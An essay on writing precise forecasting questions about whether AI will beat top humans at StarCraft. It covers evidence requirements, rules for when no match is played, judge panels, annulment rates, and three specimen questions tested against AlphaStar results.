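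Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasts are most valuable when somebody commissions them for a particular decision, but that most AI questions have aimed at general understanding. For example, somebody deciding whether to fund a prize match wants to know how likely a laboratory is to enter. A researcher studying whether trained programs can adapt needs a result on unfamiliar maps, and the opponent's exact rank matters little.

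So it makes sense to write the purpose down first and use it to settle the rest:

1. State in one sentence what the answer should reveal, and to whom.
2. Choose the edition, build, races, maps, interface, speed limit, opponent, number of games and definition of the program. Leave out any condition that would not change what the answer reveals.
3. Name the evidence for each condition.
4. Set the deadline.
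5. Write rules for odd cases, including the case in which nobody plays.
6. Ask somebody who has not seen the purpose to resolve the draft for several past matches, and repair whatever they find unclear.

The question's purpose belongs in the background text. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, administrators resolve a question from its criteria, and background material matters only in rare cases or for older questions. Every condition must therefore be in the criteria, even if the background makes it seem obvious.

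Most of the evidence is cheap to record during a match and impossible to reconstruct afterwards:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Edition and build | Replay files, which carry the full version number |
| Interface and fog of war | A log of everything the program received |
| Speed limit | A log of every command and its time, which a judge can compare with the replay |
| One unchanged program | A checksum that the organiser publishes before the first game |
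| Authorship | The source code |
| The opponent's standing | A saved copy of the ranking or tournament result |
| No hidden losses | An announcement before the first game, and a replay of every game |

If no organiser is likely to publish some item, the author should drop the condition or accept a written statement instead.

The criteria also have to say which sources count. Metaculus's definition of a "credible source" generally excludes unsourced claims on social media and personal websites, but includes public posts by an authoritative source responsible for the subject. McPheeters runs the StarSkirmish contest and announces its results on social media, so a resolver could argue that his posts do or do not qualify. Adding this sentence to the criteria prevents the ambiguity: "The organiser's own announcement counts as a source, wherever it appears."

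Metaculus recommends "before" over "by" for deadlines. "Before 1 January 2029" means before that day begins. The question also needs a deadline for publishing the result, because a result may be announced well after the match. DeepMind took 36 days to announce its win over MaNa, and during that time anyone who had heard the result could have made a perfect forecast. For events that happen at an unknown time, such as rocket launches, Metaculus suggests closing the question retroactively at some point before the event begins. The same rule works for a question about who will win a match.

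Odd cases mostly affect one game, so the penalty should apply only to that game. If a program crashes or breaks the speed limit in the fourth game, it can lose that game. Cancelling the whole match could discard a clear result because of a trivial fault.

### If nobody stages a match

The most likely edge case is that no qualifying match takes place, as may have happened with SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050's question about the top-10 players. A question writer can handle this in several ways, and each changes what the probability means.

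Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that some laboratory will have a strong program by the deadline. A strong program would win a series against the champion 90% of the time, and otherwise the best available program would win 10% of the time. A laboratory with a strong program would arrange a match half the time, and one with a weak program only 5% of the time. The chance that a match takes place is

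0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

and the chance that a match takes place and the program wins is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1385.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 75% chance of a win if there is a match. If somebody could force a match to happen whatever the laboratories wanted, the chance of a win would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. One set of beliefs therefore gives very different forecasts:

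| If there is no match | Forecast | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The question resolves no | 14% | Somebody stages a match and the AI wins |
| The question is void | 75% | The AI wins, if somebody stages a match |
| Judges estimate the AI's chance of winning | 34% | The AI would win if it had to play |
| A conditional pair | 19% and 75% | Somebody stages a match; the AI wins if they do |

Resolving the question as "no" if no match is played ensures that it always resolves, and this suits a question about what will happen in the world. But it measures ability poorly, because the forecast probability would double if laboratories became twice as willing to play, even if no program improved.

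**Voiding the question** removes the doubt about whether anyone will play, but the resulting probability is easy to misread. The 75% is more than twice the 34% because the laboratories that volunteer have strong programs. Someone who saw only "75%" might conclude that AI had probably overtaken the champion, which this forecaster does not believe. Forecasters also have little reason to research a question that will be void four times in five, since Metaculus doesn't score void questions.

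The question text must define a qualifying match without mentioning who won. A question that resolves yes if an AI beats the champion and is otherwise void can never resolve no, so everyone should answer 100%. Metaculus annuls questions that lack a clear way to resolve no, even if a qualifying event occurs. If it did not, experienced forecasters would learn to spot such questions and push their answers towards yes.

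**A conditional pair** gives both numbers. On Metaculus, the parent question would be whether a qualifying match takes place before the deadline, and the child whether the program wins it. Forecasters predict the child for each answer to the parent, and Metaculus annuls the branch that does not come true. Multiplying 18.5% by 75% gives the 14%, so the pair provides everything the first two rules do. It doesn't remove the effect of laboratories choosing when to play, but it lets readers see that the 75% depends on an unlikely event. A conditional pair is probably the best default for StarCraft.

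### Asking judges what would have happened

None of these rules measures ability alone. For that, somebody has to judge matches that nobody played.

Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, introduce a standing panel for such cases, made up of researchers with technical expertise in AI. In their example, someone in 2000 predicts that by 2020 a program will reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing itself. DeepMind's methods for chess and Go would very plausibly have worked for Othello too, but nobody had bothered to build a powerful program this way, so strictly speaking the prediction failed. The panel could instead judge whether it was more than 95% confident that somebody could have built one with the technology of 2020 and a fixed budget.

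Any forecasting project could apply to the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of volunteers. On its request form, the council promises to say within a week whether it can take a case. The founders acknowledged that they still had to work out the incentives and the wording of questions.

When a panel resolves a question, forecasters are predicting what the judges will think of the program rather than how well it will play. The two will be close only if the judges are well informed. A panel of Dodge and Churchill, the two researchers who disagreed about AlphaStar's ladder results, would have deadlocked. The criteria should at least specify how many judges there are, how the organisers choose them, what evidence they see and how they vote.

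The confidence required of the judges also affects the forecast. In the example above, even judges who knew everything about the strong program would give it only a 90% chance. If they had to be 95% sure to say yes, they would say no whenever there was no match, and the forecast would fall back to 14%. The forecast reaches 34% only if the question resolves to the judges' probability instead of to yes or no.

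*Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, relies on a single judge. If no test settled the matter, the market would resolve to its author's credence that one engineer could reach the standard in four months with a pre-2026 AI. The author promised not to bet. This method takes little effort and avoids the need for a threshold, but traders have to predict one person's opinion, and nobody can show that this opinion was wrong.

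Testing a frozen program can replace some of this judgment. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, one person argued that a new model could fairly take the most recent Olympiad afterwards, provided it had not seen the problems. In the StarCraft equivalent, the developers submit a program before the deadline, and the match can take place up to a year later. The result still shows what was possible at the deadline, although somebody has to be willing to arrange the match.

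### How often questions fail anyway

Planned voiding differs from annulment, which happens when a question's text turns out not to work. Metaculus (2021) opened question 7024, *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?*, with a closing date at the end of 2299, but has since annulled it. Before the annulment, 185 people had made forecasts, with a median of August 2032, and none received a score.

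The label "Annulled" covers both gaps in a question's text and false assumptions behind it, so the label alone doesn't show what the author should have done differently. Publishing a short reason with each annulment would make it more useful to later authors.

A related Metaculus question on whether an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030 recently stood at 98%. The median of August 2032 on question 7024 implies that its forecasters gave less than 50% for 2030. Some of the gap may come from people who forecast years ago and never returned, but the wording also matters, because "better than humans" and "beats professionals in a tournament" are different claims.

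*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measured how often machine-written questions fail. Language-model agents drafted 14,073 questions about events in late 2025, and other agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. After this filter and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about one in nine.

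A human expert later resolved 100 of these by hand and found three that needed annulment. Bosse and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare this favourably with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, but the comparison is weak evidence that the agents write clearer questions than people do, because 8% lies inside the interval and the two sets of questions covered different subjects and periods. Other forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions and judged 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

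All three failures came from missing data rather than vague wording. A US government shutdown stopped one series of figures, and in the other two cases the sources allowed by the question did not publish the data needed to resolve it. A question that carefully defines "top human" could still fail in the same way, for instance if it relies on a ranking that closes.

The automated resolver was worse at detecting such failures than at answering sound questions. In the 100 cases, it gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two of the three broken questions. It also had trouble confirming that obscure events had *not* happened, and a Brood War match on a minor live stream would be obscure. The criteria can reduce this problem by requiring the organiser to report the match to the forecasting platform, so that the resolver has only one place to check.

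These questions were open for less than three months. A StarCraft question that runs for several years gives its sources much longer to disappear.

### Precision against relevance

Each added condition removes a possible dispute, but it also makes a real achievement more likely to fail the criteria. Suppose a laboratory stages a match that nearly everyone accepts as a win over a top human, and the match has a 90% chance of meeting each of the ten conditions in a question written years earlier. If the conditions are independent, the probability of meeting all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. The question would resolve no about two times in three, despite the wide agreement that the event had happened. At 98% per condition, the probability of meeting all ten would be 82%.

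The question writer can therefore gain a lot by choosing conditions that a laboratory is likely to meet without knowing about them. "Any build that Battle.net required in the past 12 months" is as informative to the resolver as "build 5.0.15.96883", and a laboratory that has never read the question will probably comply. A requirement to announce the match 30 days ahead is riskier, since it would exclude all of AlphaStar's wins in December 2018. A sealed, dated notice to the forecasting platform would also stop a laboratory from hiding its losses, without requiring it to announce the match publicly.

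Sempere sees the same dilemma across AI forecasting. One colleague knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". A question writer can leave such a term vague, so that forecasters answer slightly different questions, or spend a lot of effort making it precise. Sempere likes neither option and recommends an approach from the think tank CSET: asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. He warns that this requires more resources and that forecasters may find near-identical questions dull.

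For StarCraft, the questions can form steps, each adding one condition to the step before. Suppose forecasters give these probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI beats a professional | 40% |
| 2. It also keeps to a speed limit | 25% |
| 3. It also plays on randomly drawn maps | 20% |
| 4. The opponent is also a champion | 5% |

The gap between the first two steps is a 15% chance that an AI beats a professional but never does so under the speed limit. The 15-point gap before the last step reflects how much harder it is to beat a champion, or to persuade one to play. A single question about "a top human" would not show either gap. An author who wants one number for an index can use the sum of the probabilities, 0.90, which is the expected number of steps that AI will reach.

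On Metaculus these steps could be a question group, in which each step is scored separately and forecasters could give a later step a higher probability than an earlier one. They could instead be a single multiple-choice question about the highest step that any AI reaches. The probabilities would then be 60% for none and 15%, 5%, 15% and 5% for the four steps in order. Because these must add up to 100%, forecasters can't contradict themselves. They also get one score instead of four closely related ones.

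Steps only work if meeting a higher one always means meeting the lower ones. If only the first match counted, an AI could lose its first match without a speed limit and later win one with a limit, meeting the higher step but not the lower one. Every match therefore has to count, even though this lets laboratories try repeatedly.

### Three specimen questions

These rules apply to all three specimens:

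> Dates are in UTC. The human plays by hand, with the race they used in most of their tournament games in the previous 12 months. The program may use any interface but receives no information that the fog of war hides. Within 60 days of the last game, the organiser publishes a replay of every game and a written description of the interface and any speed limit. The organiser's own announcement counts as a source.

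> A side loses a game if its equipment or software fails during it. A program also loses any game in which it breaks a condition. If the game server fails, the players repeat the game. A player who withdraws after the first game has started loses the remaining games. A match does not count if the published evidence leaves it unclear whether the match met a condition.

The last sentence makes a "yes" harder to reach, but it means the resolver doesn't have to choose between "yes" and "void" when the evidence is poor.

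The sample question for Brood War is meant to test whether any bot, built by any method, can beat an active professional. It is written as a conditional pair because nobody seems to have staged such a match since 2017.

> **Parent:** Before 1 January 2029, will a program and a leading professional complete a best-of-seven match at Brood War?

> **Child:** Will the program win the first such match?

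> The match uses Brood War 1.16.1 or any version of StarCraft: Remastered with the same unit statistics and rules. The human has reached the semi-finals of the ASL, or of the same league under a later name, in the 24 months before the match. They use their own mouse, keyboard and hotkeys. The organiser publicly announces the human and the dates at least 30 days before the first game, and chooses the maps from the latest ASL season.

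> Any program counts, whoever or whatever wrote it. It may act at any speed, but may use only the engine tricks that AIIDE's 2025 rules permit. The organiser publishes a checksum of the program's files before the first game, and the program uses the same files in every game. If no qualifying match takes place, the parent question resolves no and the child question is void.

The Legacy of the Void question is meant to show how far a win depends on speed, a favourable map and the choice of opponent. The question has steps, and it resolves "no" if nobody plays, because it is about what laboratories will publicly achieve.

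> **Title:** What is the highest of these steps that an AI will reach at StarCraft II before 1 January 2029?

> For every step, the same program plays five games against one opponent and wins at least three. They play StarCraft II: Legacy of the Void on a build that Battle.net required at some time in the previous 12 months, and on maps from the ranked pool of that period. Every series that meets these conditions counts.

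> **Step 1:** The opponent has played in the main StarCraft II event at the Esports World Cup in 2025 or later.

> **Step 2:** The conditions of step 1 apply, and software limits the program to 22 commands in any five-second period. Each selection and each order counts as one command, including repeats.

> **Step 3:** As step 2, and the organiser draws the map for each game at random from the current ranked pool.

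> **Step 4:** All the conditions of step 3 hold, and the opponent has won that event in 2025 or later and uses their own mouse, keyboard and hotkeys.

> If no AI reaches step 1, the answer is "none".

Using new maps tests whether a program can play well on terrain that neither it nor its developers could have prepared for. The deadline applies to the program, and the match may take place later.

> **Title:** Will a StarCraft II program submitted before 1 January 2029 beat a professional on maps made afterwards?

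> The developers submit the program before 1 January 2029, and nobody may change it afterwards. The organiser publishes its checksum. A designer who has never worked for the developers then makes five maps with the standard rules of Legacy of the Void. Both sides receive each map one hour before the first game on it.

> The opponent meets the standard in step 1 above and uses their own mouse, keyboard and hotkeys. The speed limit in step 2 applies. The players complete 40 games, eight on each map and at most eight a day, all on one build that Battle.net required in the 12 months before the submission. The program needs 26 wins. Only the first match that meets these conditions counts, and it must end before 1 January 2030. If no match qualifies, the question is void.

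### Testing the specimens

The table applies the specimen questions to four real results as if they had been open at the time. For the AlphaStar events, a top-16 finish on the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit counts as a place at the Esports World Cup. When a result fails several conditions, the cell lists the easiest one to check.

| Result | Brood War | Legacy of the Void | New maps |
|---|---|---|---|
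| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa, December 2018 | Does not count: edition | TLO: does not count, because he did not play his usual race. MaNa: **step 1 doubtful**, because of "the same program"; steps 2–4 fail on the speed limit | Does not count: the map existed before DeepMind trained the program |
| Live game against MaNa, January 2019 | Does not count: edition | Does not count: one game instead of five | Does not count: one game instead of 40 |
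| AlphaStar on the ladder, 2019 | Does not count: edition | **Step 1 doubtful**, because of "five games against one opponent"; steps 2–4 fail because its speed limit ignored repeats | Does not count: official maps instead of new ones |
| A GPT-6 Astra bot beats a human-written bot in StarSkirmish, 2026 | Does not count: no human plays by hand | Does not count: edition | Does not count: edition |

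Careful readers could disagree about the two cells marked "doubtful". One reader could say that the five agents MaNa faced in December 2018 are five programs. Another could say that AlphaStar is one program that contains several networks, as DeepMind's use of a single name suggests. Step 1 is supposed to record the least demanding version of the claim, so the looser reading fits better:

For every step, the program must play five games against one opponent and win at least three. The developers may use a different program or neural network in each game.

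With this change, the win over MaNa reaches step 1. An author who cares about exploitable habits could add a further step requiring one frozen program.

The trouble with the ladder result is that AlphaStar often met professionals there. If it happened to play one of them five times and won three, a reader could add those games together and call them a series. The person on the other side would have had no idea that the games belonged to a contest. One more sentence rules this out:

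> Before the first game, the opponent knows that all five games are against a program.

MaNa knew that he was playing a program, so this sentence doesn't change the verdict on his match. Another possible repair was to require both sides to sign an agreement on the number of games. That would also exclude the ladder, but a resolver would then need proof of what DeepMind and MaNa had signed. Because a repair can create a new doubt like this, an author should rerun the whole table after each one.

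The right-hand column has no doubtful cells, but this is weak evidence that the new-maps question is sound. All four results fail it at an early and obvious condition, so they never reach its more delicate clauses. An invented case tests it better. Suppose that during the hour before a game, the program plays thousands of practice games against itself on the new map and saves what it learns. One reader could object that this changes the program. Another could reply that its files are the same and that the human is using the hour to practise too. The clause needs to choose:

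> During that hour, the human may practise on the map, and the program may analyse it, play against itself and save notes. The program does this without help from anyone, on the computer it uses in the match. Its code and neural network weights do not change.
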